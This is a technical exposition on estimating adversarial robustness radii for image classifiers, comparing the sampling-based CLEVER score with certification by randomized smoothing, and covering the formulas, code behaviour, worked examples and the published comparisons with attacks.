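# Randomized smoothing and CLEVER: the cost and reliability of robustness radii estimated by sampling

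## Robustness radii, Lipschitz constants and two ways of sampling

The robustness radius of an input to a classifier is a distance such that the classifier's answer stays the same if the input moves by less than that distance. The idea comes from the study of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a neural network give a wrong answer. These perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a network can pass many tests on ordinary noisy inputs and still fail against an attacker. A radius is meant to cover every perturbation up to a given size, including those nobody has tried.

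Two methods for computing a radius rely on random sampling. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave randomized smoothing the form that most later work uses. Both methods draw random points near the input, run the network on them and turn the results into a distance. Both work on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. The two distances come from the same short formula, but they differ in kind because each method has to estimate a different part of it.

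### Distances, attacks and certificates

An input is a list of d numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel), and a perturbation δ adds a number to each of them. The size of δ is measured by its ℓp norm, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p). For p = 2 this is Euclidean length, for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute change. A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, and adding 0.01 to every one of them gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 but an ℓ2 norm of about 3.9. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps (the full range), a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

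The quantity of interest is the minimum adversarial distortion, the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such perturbations. If it finds one of norm 0.7, the minimum is at most 0.7, so a successful attack gives an upper bound. A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack may succeed, and researchers have broken many proposed defences with better attacks.

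A proof that no perturbation of norm 0.4 or less changes the answer is called a certificate, and 0.4 is a certified radius. This gives a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Together with the attack at 0.7, it places the true minimum between 0.4 and 0.7. Finding that minimum exactly is hard. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that complete verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units (the common unit that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero). In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit of exact methods at networks with about 100,000 activations.

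A certified radius guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same within that distance of an image, even if the classifier is confidently wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size.

### The margin-over-Lipschitz rule

A neural network classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For the class c predicted at an input x₀ and a rival class j, the difference between their scores is g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). Its value at x₀ is the margin, which a single forward pass (one evaluation of the network on one input) gives exactly. The rival can overtake the predicted class only once g has fallen to zero. How far the input must move for that to happen depends on the margin and on how fast g can fall as the input moves.

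A function g has Lipschitz constant L on a region if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of points x and y in that region. The constant is global if the region is the whole input space, and local if it is a stated ball around x₀. A local constant is never larger than the global one and is often much smaller, because a network may be steepest far from x₀.

The radius follows in two steps. Setting y = x₀ and x = x₀ + δ in the inequality gives

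g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays at or above zero as long as ‖δ‖ ≤ g(x₀)/L. Therefore

radius = margin ÷ Lipschitz constant.

With a local constant L, the argument works only inside the ball where the constant holds. If that ball has radius R, the radius one can claim is the smaller of g(x₀)/L and R. For example, a margin of 30 and a local constant of 4 would give 7.5, but if the constant holds only in a ball of radius 5, one can claim only 5.

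If the Lipschitz constant is underestimated, the resulting radius can be too large. Suppose that the margin is 2 and that, in some direction, it falls steadily by 4 per unit of distance, which is the fastest it can fall anywhere. The Lipschitz constant is then 4, the radius is 0.5, and the margin reaches zero at exactly that distance. If someone estimates the constant as 2, the rule gives a radius of 1.0. This is false, because a perturbation of length 0.6 in that direction takes the margin to 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the network predicts the rival. An estimate of 8 would give a radius of 0.25, which is smaller than necessary but true. The rule therefore produces a certificate only when the estimate is known to be an upper bound on the constant.

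With more than two classes, one applies the rule to each rival class and keeps the smallest radius. The class with the second-highest score does not always give the smallest radius. In the example, another class with a margin of 3 and a constant of 10 would have a radius of 0.3, which is smaller than the runner-up's even though its score is lower.

Some papers state the rule with an extra factor. Brau and colleagues and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) start from the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores instead of the constant of the difference between two scores. Two scores can change in opposite directions, so in the ℓ2 case the denominator becomes √2 times the vector's constant. CLEVER uses the constant of the difference and doesn't need this factor.

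The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Luo and colleagues list exact computation as NP-hard in general. Multiplying the constants of ordinary feed-forward layers gives an upper bound for the whole network, but this bound is usually far too large, which makes the resulting radius far too small. One line of research, covered in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, builds every layer with a constant of 1, so that a certificate requires only a single forward pass. This does not help with a network that has already been trained conventionally. A large margin alone does not show that such a network is robust, since a steep enough function can lose a large margin over a tiny distance.

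### Gradients and the dual norm

The gradient ∇g lists how quickly g changes with each input number. If g is smooth, its Lipschitz constant over a ball is the largest gradient norm in that ball. The straight line from x₀ to a point x₀ + δ in the ball stays inside the ball, so g changes along it by at most the largest gradient norm times the distance. ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists, but Weng and colleagues prove that the bound still holds, because a straight line crosses only finitely many kinks and one can add up the changes in g between them.

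When the perturbation is measured in the ℓp norm, the gradient is measured in the dual norm, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The two norms are generally different. A small step δ changes g by roughly the dot product of ∇g and δ. Hölder's inequality bounds this product by ‖∇g‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, and some δ always attains the bound.

For example, an input with two numbers might have a gradient of (3, 4). Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can change both numbers by the full amount, each in its harmful direction. The effects add, so the rate of change is 3 + 4 = 7, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. An ℓ1 limit applies to the total change, so the attacker changes only the more sensitive number, and the rate is 4, the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best direction is along the gradient, and the rate is 5, the ℓ2 norm, because ℓ2 is its own dual. Someone who measured the gradient in ℓ2 but reported an ℓ∞ radius would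 use a constant of 5 instead of 7 and claim a radius 40 percent too large.

### Where randomized smoothing gets its constant

Randomized smoothing replaces the trained network with a smoothed classifier instead of measuring the network's steepness. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the trained network, called the base classifier, is most likely to assign to an input x after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added. Let p_A(x) be the probability that the base classifier assigns this leading class to a noisy copy of x. This probability changes gradually as x moves, even across the base classifier's decision boundaries, because a small move shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly and the old and new distributions mostly overlap.

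The limit on how quickly p_A can change is easier to see on a different scale. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) recasts the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues as a Lipschitz property. For every base classifier, the probability of any class under Gaussian noise, measured on the scale of Φ⁻¹, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance.

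The reason is a worst case that Cohen and colleagues identify. Among all base classifiers that give the leading class with probability p_A at x, the one that loses that class fastest when x moves by δ has a single flat boundary at right angles to δ. They show this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests. For that classifier, the probability after the move is exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). On the transformed scale, it falls linearly with ‖δ‖ at a rate of 1/σ, and no other base classifier with the same p_A can give a lower probability.

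The margin-over-Lipschitz rule now applies directly. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up class. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and since each of the two terms can move by 1/σ per unit of distance, their difference has constant 2/σ. The radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

the formula of Cohen and colleagues. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the margin is about 2.93, the constant is 4 and the radius is 0.73. If one knows only p_A, one can assume the worst, that a single rival takes all the remaining probability. The formula then shortens to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), here 0.64.

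*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also expresses the smoothing radius as a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. When a bound on the base classifier's own Lipschitz constant is available, it obtains a smaller constant and hence a larger radius. The 1/σ result assumes that σ is the same everywhere. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ vary from input to input, so it has to limit its radius to the ball in which σ stays constant, which is a counterpart to the cap. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the lemma to bound the probability itself. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it guarantees that the leading class keeps a probability of at least 0.75 anywhere within distance 0.3.

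The theorem holds for any base classifier, whatever its size and even if it has no Lipschitz constant. The attention layers in transformer networks, for instance, have no global Lipschitz constant. The guarantee is tied to a particular norm, however. Gaussian noise yields ℓ2 radii, while the rule behind CLEVER holds for any p ≥ 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that no ℓ2 ball larger than the one the theorem gives can be certified from the base classifier's class probabilities alone.

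### A probability at one point and a maximum over a ball

Each method therefore has to estimate only one part of the fraction. CLEVER computes the margin exactly from the network's outputs but has to estimate the Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing takes the constant from a theorem but has to estimate the margin, which depends only on class probabilities at the input. These two estimation problems differ greatly in difficulty.

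A probability is easy to estimate with a known risk of error. The network either assigns a noisy copy to the leading class or does not, so the number of copies assigned to that class follows a binomial distribution, regardless of the network's internal structure. Standard statistics then gives a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α, which the user chooses and often sets to 0.001. The theorem still holds with this bound in place of p_A, so the resulting radius is certified with confidence at least 1 − α. Because of sampling error, this radius is usually smaller than the one the true p_A would give.

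A maximum is harder to estimate by sampling than a probability. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm in a ball, and the steepest region may occupy very little of that ball. If it fills one millionth of the volume, half a million points drawn uniformly will all miss it about 60 percent of the time, and nothing in the sample will show this. By contrast, a region that contains one millionth of the noisy copies can change p_A by at most one millionth. The largest gradient norm in a sample also never exceeds the true maximum, so any error from plain sampling makes the constant too low and the radius too large, as in the invented example. CLEVER tries to correct for this by fitting an extreme-value distribution to the sampled maxima and extrapolating, but it does not state the probability that the resulting estimate is too low.

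A CLEVER score is therefore an estimated radius, not a certified one. Weng and colleagues describe it as an estimate of a lower bound, though they also list "strong theoretical guarantees" among its advantages. Those guarantees apply to the formula with the true Lipschitz constant in the denominator, not to a score computed from an estimate of that constant.

The experiments of Weng and colleagues show that the CLEVER score can be false as a lower bound, which happens whenever an attack succeeds at a distance below the score. They computed scores for three ImageNet networks and compared them with perturbations found by the attack of Carlini and Wagner, a strong ℓ2 attack. With a randomly chosen target class, the score was false in ℓ2 for 2 percent of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 23 percent on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues add that on Inception-v3 the score and the attack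 distance differed by fairly little in these cases. The gap was wide on a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, where the average score was 0.599 and the average attack distance 0.262 with the runner-up class as the target. Scores that the attack did not contradict may still be false, since a better attack could succeed at a smaller distance. Luo and colleagues also conclude in their review that CLEVER scales well and often tracks local steepness closely, but does not yield a formal certificate.

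### Which classifier the radius belongs to

The two radii also apply to different classifiers. CLEVER estimates a radius for the base network, while randomized smoothing certifies one for the smoothed classifier. The certified radius gives no protection if the base network is deployed without the noise and the vote. The two classifiers can even assign different classes to the same input. More noise also lowers accuracy. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67 percent of unperturbed images at σ = 0.25, 57 percent at σ = 0.5 and 44 percent at σ = 1.0.

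The distinction disappears for a linear classifier with two classes. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged and that the smoothing radius, computed from the exact probability, equals the true distance to the boundary. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives the same distance, as long as the result stays below the cap, and a single gradient gives that constant exactly because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. For deep networks, which are far from linear, the robustness of the base classifier is a poor guide to that of the smoothed one. Salman and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses perturbed inputs that fool the base classifier, made the base classifier hold up well against attacks. But its certified accuracy after smoothing was noticeably lower than when they trained on perturbations aimed at the smoothed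 classifier.

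## How to compute a CLEVER score

CLEVER works on a trained network without retraining it or adding noise to its inputs at prediction time. It needs only the network's class scores and their gradients with respect to the input. For one input x₀ and one rival class j, the algorithm of Weng and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Choose the rival class j, the ℓp norm for measuring perturbations and the radius R of the ball to search. The choice of p also fixes the dual norm ℓq for the gradients.
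2. Compute the margin g(x₀) with one forward pass.
3. Draw N_s points uniformly and independently from the ball of radius R around x₀.
4. Compute the gradient of g at each point by backpropagation and take its ℓq norm.
5. Keep the largest of the N_s norms and discard the others.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are N_b batch maxima.
7. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable. The upper end point of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
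8. Divide the margin by the end point. The CLEVER score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

The class scores should be the network's raw outputs (logits), before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. When a network is very confident, its probabilities hardly change with the input, so their gradients are close to zero and carry little information. In the public code, Weng and Zhang's script for collecting gradients, *estimate_gradient_norm.py*, uses the logits for this reason.

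*CLEVER*, Zhang's guide to that code, scores one ImageNet photograph of a bustard using a ResNet-50 with N_s = 512 and N_b = 100, so each score takes 51,200 gradient evaluations. The ℓ2 score is 0.132 for ptarmigan, the class the network ranks second; 0.612 for pay-phone, a randomly chosen class; and 0.644 for chickadee, the class it ranks last. Carlini and Wagner's attack made the network assign the photograph to these classes at distances of 0.160, 0.820 and 0.853, so the scores are 75 to 83 percent of the attack distances.

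The names of the two sampling settings often cause confusion. In their pseudocode, Weng and colleagues call N_b the "batch size", although it is the number of batches. Elsewhere they call it the number of samples, so the 2.9 seconds they report for "1 sample" on MobileNet is the time for a batch of 1,024 points. In the public code, the option -i sets N_b and -N sets N_s, while the variable batch_size is the number of inputs the network processes at once.

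### Untargeted scores

The algorithm above gives a targeted score, which concerns a change in the network's prediction to one particular class. The untargeted score, which concerns a change to any other class, is the smallest of the targeted scores for all the other classes. Computing it takes nine runs of the algorithm for a network with ten classes and 999 for an ImageNet network.

Zhang says the untargeted score takes a great deal of computation for datasets with many classes, and suggests the score for the runner-up class as a rough substitute. Results from Weng and colleagues suggest that this substitute is often too large. They computed both scores for four networks trained on CIFAR-10 and four trained on MNIST. The average ℓ2 score for the runner-up class was between 1.2 and 2.7 times the average untargeted score. The two averages come from different numbers of images (500 and 100),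 but this probably explains little of the gap, because the average distances at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded differed by only about 5 percent. The runner-up is therefore a good predictor of the class an attack will reach first, but another class often has the lowest CLEVER score.

### Why a reverse Weibull distribution

The largest gradient norm in a batch is a random number that usually falls short of the true maximum in the ball. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes how such maxima behave in large samples. Suppose that Y₁, …, Y_n are independent draws from a distribution with cumulative distribution function F. The probability that all of them are at most y is F(y)^n, so this is the distribution function of their maximum. As n grows, the maximum crowds towards the upper end of the distribution, and its shape becomes visible only after shifting and rescaling. The theorem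 states that if some choice of constants a_n > 0 and b_n makes F(a_n·y + b_n)^n converge to a distribution G that does not put all its probability on one value, then G belongs to one of three families:

- Gumbel distributions, which have no upper or lower limit
- Fréchet distributions, which have a lower limit and a long upper tail
- reverse Weibull distributions, which have an upper limit, the end point a_W

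The reverse Weibull distribution function is

G(y) = exp(−((a_W − y)/b_W)^c_W) for y < a_W, and 1 for y ≥ a_W,

where b_W sets the scale and c_W the shape.

Weng and colleagues argue that if g has a finite Lipschitz constant, its gradient norms have an upper limit, so the limiting distribution must have one too. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit, called its end point, which here is the largest gradient norm in the ball.

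This argument makes the reverse Weibull family plausible but does not prove that it applies. The rescaled maxima of some bounded quantities converge to a Gumbel distribution instead, and those of others, including the gradient norms of ReLU networks, have no usable limit. A ReLU network is linear within each of finitely many regions, so its gradient norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for networks with one hidden layer. With enough points per batch, every batch would have the same maximum, leaving no distribution to fit. In practice, a large network has so many regions that the batch maxima vary almost continuously. The reverse Weibull distribution is then an approximation whose quality can differ between images.

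How much the fit improves on the largest sampled gradient norm depends on how the norms are distributed. Suppose the true maximum is 10, each batch has 1,024 points, and the norms are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The batch maxima then fall short of 10 by only about 0.01 on average. The shape parameter c_W is 1, and the largest sampled norm would be nearly as accurate as the fitted end point.

Now suppose that large gradients are rare, so that the chance of a norm above 10 − t is (t/10)^20. The average batch maximum is then about 3.1, and the largest norm in 500 batches is typically about 4.9. Using that norm as the constant would make the radius about twice as large as it should be. The batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution with c_W = 20 and an end point of 10, so a perfect fit would recover the true constant. But the end point lies about 16 standard deviations above the average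 maximum, so it has to be estimated from the shape of data far below it.

### The fit and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Weng and Zhang note in *clever.py*, the script that turns the collected gradient norms into scores, that in a plain maximum-likelihood fit the optimiser sometimes diverges to very large values of all three parameters. The optimiser can also settle on a bad fit if the starting shape is too far from the true one. The script therefore runs the fit from seven starting shapes between 0.1 and 100, and adds a penalty of 0.01 times the square of the shape to the quantity that the optimiser minimises. The penalty makes the fit more stable. It also favours small shapes, which generally put the end point closer to the data, so when the true shape is large it lowers the constant and raises the radius.

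The script chooses among the seven fits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the observed maxima and the fitted curve. The test's p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the maxima came from the fitted distribution. The script keeps the fit with the highest p-value. If even that is below 0.001, it discards the fit and uses the largest sampled norm as the constant, so the score includes no extrapolation. The output marks these cases with a p-value of −1.

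Weng and colleagues also use the test to justify using the reverse Weibull family. They count a fit as good if its p-value is above 0.05. Between 93.3 and 100 percent of images met this standard, depending on the network, norm and target class.

The end point can be wrong even when the p-value is high, because a high p-value shows only that the fitted curve resembles the bulk of the maxima. The end point lies beyond all the data, and curves with very different end points can look almost the same where the data are. For example, every fit for Inception-v3 passed the test, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack proved 23 percent of the network's ℓ2 scores false when the target class was random.

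The test is also more lenient than its p-value suggests. The usual p-value is valid only if the distribution was chosen before seeing the data. Here, fitting and testing on the same maxima raises the p-value, and picking the best of seven raises it further. Small runs also pass more easily. At the 5 percent level, the test rejects gaps above about 0.06 with 500 maxima, but only gaps above about 0.19 with 50.

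### Choosing R

R sets the size of the ball in which the Lipschitz constant must hold, and it also caps the score. If the constants were known exactly, increasing R could only raise the constant or leave it unchanged, so the margin divided by the constant would fall or stay the same. A very small ball would have a low constant but also a low cap. The largest valid radius is where the quotient equals R.

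Suppose, for example, that the margin is 2 and the constant is 4 in a ball of radius 0.3, 5 in a ball of radius 0.4 and 10 in a ball of radius 5. The smallest ball gives a quotient of 0.5, which the cap reduces to 0.3. The middle ball gives 0.4 and the largest gives 0.2, so the middle ball's value is the best of the three.

Weng and colleagues set R = 5 in all their experiments, with pixel values that span a range of 1. An ℓ2 distance of 5, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by about 45 out of 255 on MNIST, 23 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. The same R therefore allows strong noise on MNIST but barely visible noise on ImageNet. In the ℓ∞ norm, a ball of radius 5 contains every possible image.

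In high dimensions, nearly all points drawn uniformly from such a ball lie close to its surface. In a d-dimensional ball of radius R, the share of the volume within distance r of the centre is (r/R)^d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so half of the points lie beyond 0.9997R. With R = 5, even the closest of 512,000 points would typically be about 4.98 away from x₀. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Weng and colleagues, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.195. Uniform sampling therefore measures gradients at points about 25 times farther from x₀ than the nearest known adversarial examples.

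If the network is steeper far from x₀ than near it, the score will be smaller than necessary. If it is steepest near x₀, the sample will almost certainly miss the steep region, and the score may be too large. A quick check is to compute the gradient at x₀. If its norm is larger than the fitted end point, the end point is too low.

If an attack has already reached the same class at some distance, the true radius cannot be larger than that distance, so R need not be either. With R this small, one should also check the quotient before capping it at R, because the cap would hide a quotient that the attack has shown to be too large.

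### How the available code draws points

The public sampling script differs from the published description. For the ℓ2 norm, it starts from random points at a distance of about 1 from x₀, multiplies each distance by a factor drawn uniformly between 0 and 3, and clips the resulting images to the valid pixel range. So about one point in fifteen lies within 0.2 of x₀ before clipping, whereas uniform sampling from a ball of radius 5 would put almost none there.

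Cook (2025) points out in *Generate random points inside a sphere* that drawing the distance evenly in this way over-samples the region near the centre. To fill a d-dimensional ball of radius R uniformly, one draws u evenly between 0 and 1 and uses the distance R·u^(1/d). The extra points near the centre are arguably an advantage for CLEVER, because the nearest adversarial examples are there. The extreme-value theorem requires only independent draws from one distribution, which need not be uniform. But a score from this script refers to a ball of radius 3 instead of 5, and the published results may come from a different version of the code.

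By default, the sampling function draws points from an ℓ2 ball, and the fitting script computes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores from those same points. The algorithm requires points from an ℓ∞ ball for an ℓ∞ score, so the default ℓ∞ score does not follow it. The fitting script also leaves out the cap, so users have to apply it themselves. It reports the average score over all images by default, which can hide a few images with very low scores.

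The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module, part of an open-source library, provides CLEVER as two functions. The function clever_t computes a targeted score and clever_u an untargeted one. Apart from the classifier and the input, the main parameters are these:

| Parameter | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| target_class | rival class j (clever_t only) | none |
| nb_batches | N_b, the number of batches | none |
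| batch_size | N_s, the number of points per batch | none |
| radius | R | none |
| norm | p, which can be 1, 2 or infinity | none |
| c_init | starting value for the Weibull fit | 1.0 |
| pool_factor | size of the pool of random points, as a multiple of batch_size | 10 |

The toolbox's documentation does not specify how the points are distributed within the ball, so anyone comparing its scores with those from the original code would need to check the toolbox's source code. The toolbox takes a single starting value for the fit, c_init, whereas the original code uses seven. Running the toolbox with several values of c_init shows whether the score depends on the starting value.

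If a run draws all 500 batches of 1,024 points from a single pool of 10,240 random points, instead of sampling 512,000 separate points, the steepest point in the pool would appear in about a tenth of the batches. Dozens of the maxima would then be identical, although the fit assumes they are independent. A larger pool_factor reduces the overlap but takes more memory. In 32-bit numbers, a pool of 512,000 points needs about 6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and about 300 for ImageNet.

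### The 2018 comparison with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on eleven networks, with N_b = 500 and N_s = 1,024. They used four networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10: one with a single hidden layer, an ordinary seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of that convolutional network. One defended version used defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, and the other used bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output. For ImageNet they used Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. They computed targeted scores for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, leaving out images that the network misclassified.

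They compared the scores with perturbations from two attacks, both of which succeeded on every image. The Carlini–Wagner attack was stronger in ℓ2. The iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction, was generally stronger in ℓ∞. The table gives average ℓ2 distances for the Carlini–Wagner attack beside the average CLEVER scores.

| Network | Attack, runner-up class | CLEVER, runner-up class | Attack, random class | CLEVER, random class |
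|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 | 1.833 | 1.432 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 | 2.005 | 1.227 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.542 | 1.330 | 2.240 | 1.340 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.404 | 1.583 | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 | 0.673 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.296 | 0.220 | 0.624 | 0.307 |
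| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.303 | 0.103 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.212 | 0.134 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.603 | 0.439 |

Most of the average CLEVER scores are below the attack distances and of the same order of magnitude. CLEVER improves on an older way of estimating the Lipschitz constant, which Wood and Zhang proposed in 1996 for functions of one variable. That method uses the slope of g between pairs of random points. In high dimensions, the line between two random points is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the slope is far too small. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as target, the older method gave an average radius of 2.195, while CLEVER gave 0.123 and the attack succeeded at 0.188.

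On three of the eleven networks, however, the average score for the runner-up class is larger than the average attack distance. Some images on each of these networks must therefore have scores larger than their attack distances, which makes those scores false lower bounds. On the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, the average score is larger than the average attack distance for all three kinds of target class that Weng and colleagues tried.

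With the least likely class as target, the ℓ2 score was larger than the Carlini–Wagner distance for 4 percent of the ImageNet images tested on MobileNet, 4 percent on ResNet-50 and 25 percent on Inception-v3. With the runner-up class as target, the shares were 0, 1 and 15 percent. None of the ℓ∞ scores was larger than the distance found by either attack.

If an attack succeeds at a distance smaller than the CLEVER score, the estimated Lipschitz constant was too low, and dividing the score by that distance gives the minimum factor by which it was too low. For example, if the score is 0.6 and an attack succeeds at 0.5, the true constant must be at least 1.2 times the estimate.

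A score far below the attack distance is harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap may mean a more effective attack exists but hasn't been found. But the gap can also arise because the formula assumes that the margin falls along the whole path at the steepest rate found anywhere in the ball. The ℓ∞ results show how cautious this can be. On ResNet-50 with the runner-up class, the average ℓ∞ score was 0.001, while both attacks needed changes of about 0.010. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

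The comparison also assumed that the networks' gradients are informative. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that a network that rounds its inputs has zero gradient almost everywhere, so CLEVER would treat it as constant.

### Second-order CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, developed a variant that uses the curvature of g as well as its slope. The gradient at x₀ is easy to compute exactly, so the only unknown is how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves away. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this change. Let b be the gradient norm at x₀ and a the largest Hessian norm in the ball. For any perturbation δ within the ball,

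g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

Solving for the distance at which the right-hand side reaches zero gives

radius = (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x₀))) / a,

again with a cap at R. Suppose that the margin is 2, b is 4 and a is 8. The radius is then about 0.37. The first-order rule would have to allow for the steepest gradient in the ball. With R = 0.5, the norm of that gradient could be as high as 4 + 8 × 0.5 = 8, which gives a radius of only 0.25. The second-order rule can also do worse, because the Hessian norm counts curvature in every direction, including directions in which the curvature keeps the margin from falling.

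The algorithm samples points as before, but computes the norm of the Hessian at each one instead of the norm of the gradient. In ℓ2, this is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the Hessian can stretch a vector. The algorithm finds it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian until the result settles. Each point therefore takes more computation than in ordinary CLEVER.

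The variant requires a twice-differentiable function, which rules out ReLU networks but allows networks with smooth units such as tanh or softplus. A ReLU network's Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the sampled curvature would always be zero. The formula would then reduce to the margin divided by the gradient norm at x₀, which ignores changes in slope at the kinks.

Weng and colleagues compared the first-order and second-order scores on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, using N_b = 100 and N_s = 200 for both. The second-order score was larger on 82 percent of images when the target was the runner-up class, 46 percent when it was the least likely class, and 24 percent when it was a random class. With a random class, the average second-order score was 0.036 and the average first-order score was 0.049, while the average distance for the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.264. The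 average scores were below the average attack distances for all three kinds of target.

The first-order and second-order scores both use constants estimated from samples, so the larger score isn't necessarily more accurate. With exact constants, both scores would be valid lower bounds, and the larger would be closer to the true value. With estimated constants, a score can also be larger because the sample missed the most strongly curved part of the ball. The paper treats a larger second-order score as probably the more accurate one, but reporting the smaller of the two scores is more cautious.

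## How to certify a radius by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the base classifier's predicted classes on noisy inputs, not its scores or gradients. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, takes an input x, a noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and an accepted error probability α. Their usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

1. Make n₀ noisy copies of x by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. Run the base classifier on each copy and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
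2. Make n new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Call this count k.
3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the candidate.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p for which the chance of getting k or more votes out of n is exactly α. If the true probability were lower, that chance would be less than α. The bound is computed from the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, so it holds for every n and p_A.

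In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write the same bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Cohen and colleagues compute it in Python using the statsmodels function `proportion_confint` with the method "beta". That function returns a two-sided interval, so they pass it 2α and keep the lower end. Passing α instead gives a radius that is valid but slightly smaller than necessary.

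### A worked example

Suppose that σ = 0.25, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and that the candidate class receives 99,000 votes, a share of 0.99. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its probability is about 0.9890, because a class with that probability would receive 99,000 or more votes in only one run in a thousand. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.9890), which is about 0.25 × 2.29, or 0.57.

If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ, or 0.58. Sampling therefore reduces the radius by less than 2 percent here. Putting the observed share into the formula would also give 0.58, but with no useful level of confidence, because an observed share is higher than the true probability about half the time.

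With these settings, CERTIFY abstains unless the candidate class gets roughly 50,500 votes. It can therefore abstain even when one class is clearly the most probable. If the leading class has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each, the general formula with p_B = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.13 at σ = 0.25. CERTIFY abstains in this case because it assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because they observed that most of the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up.

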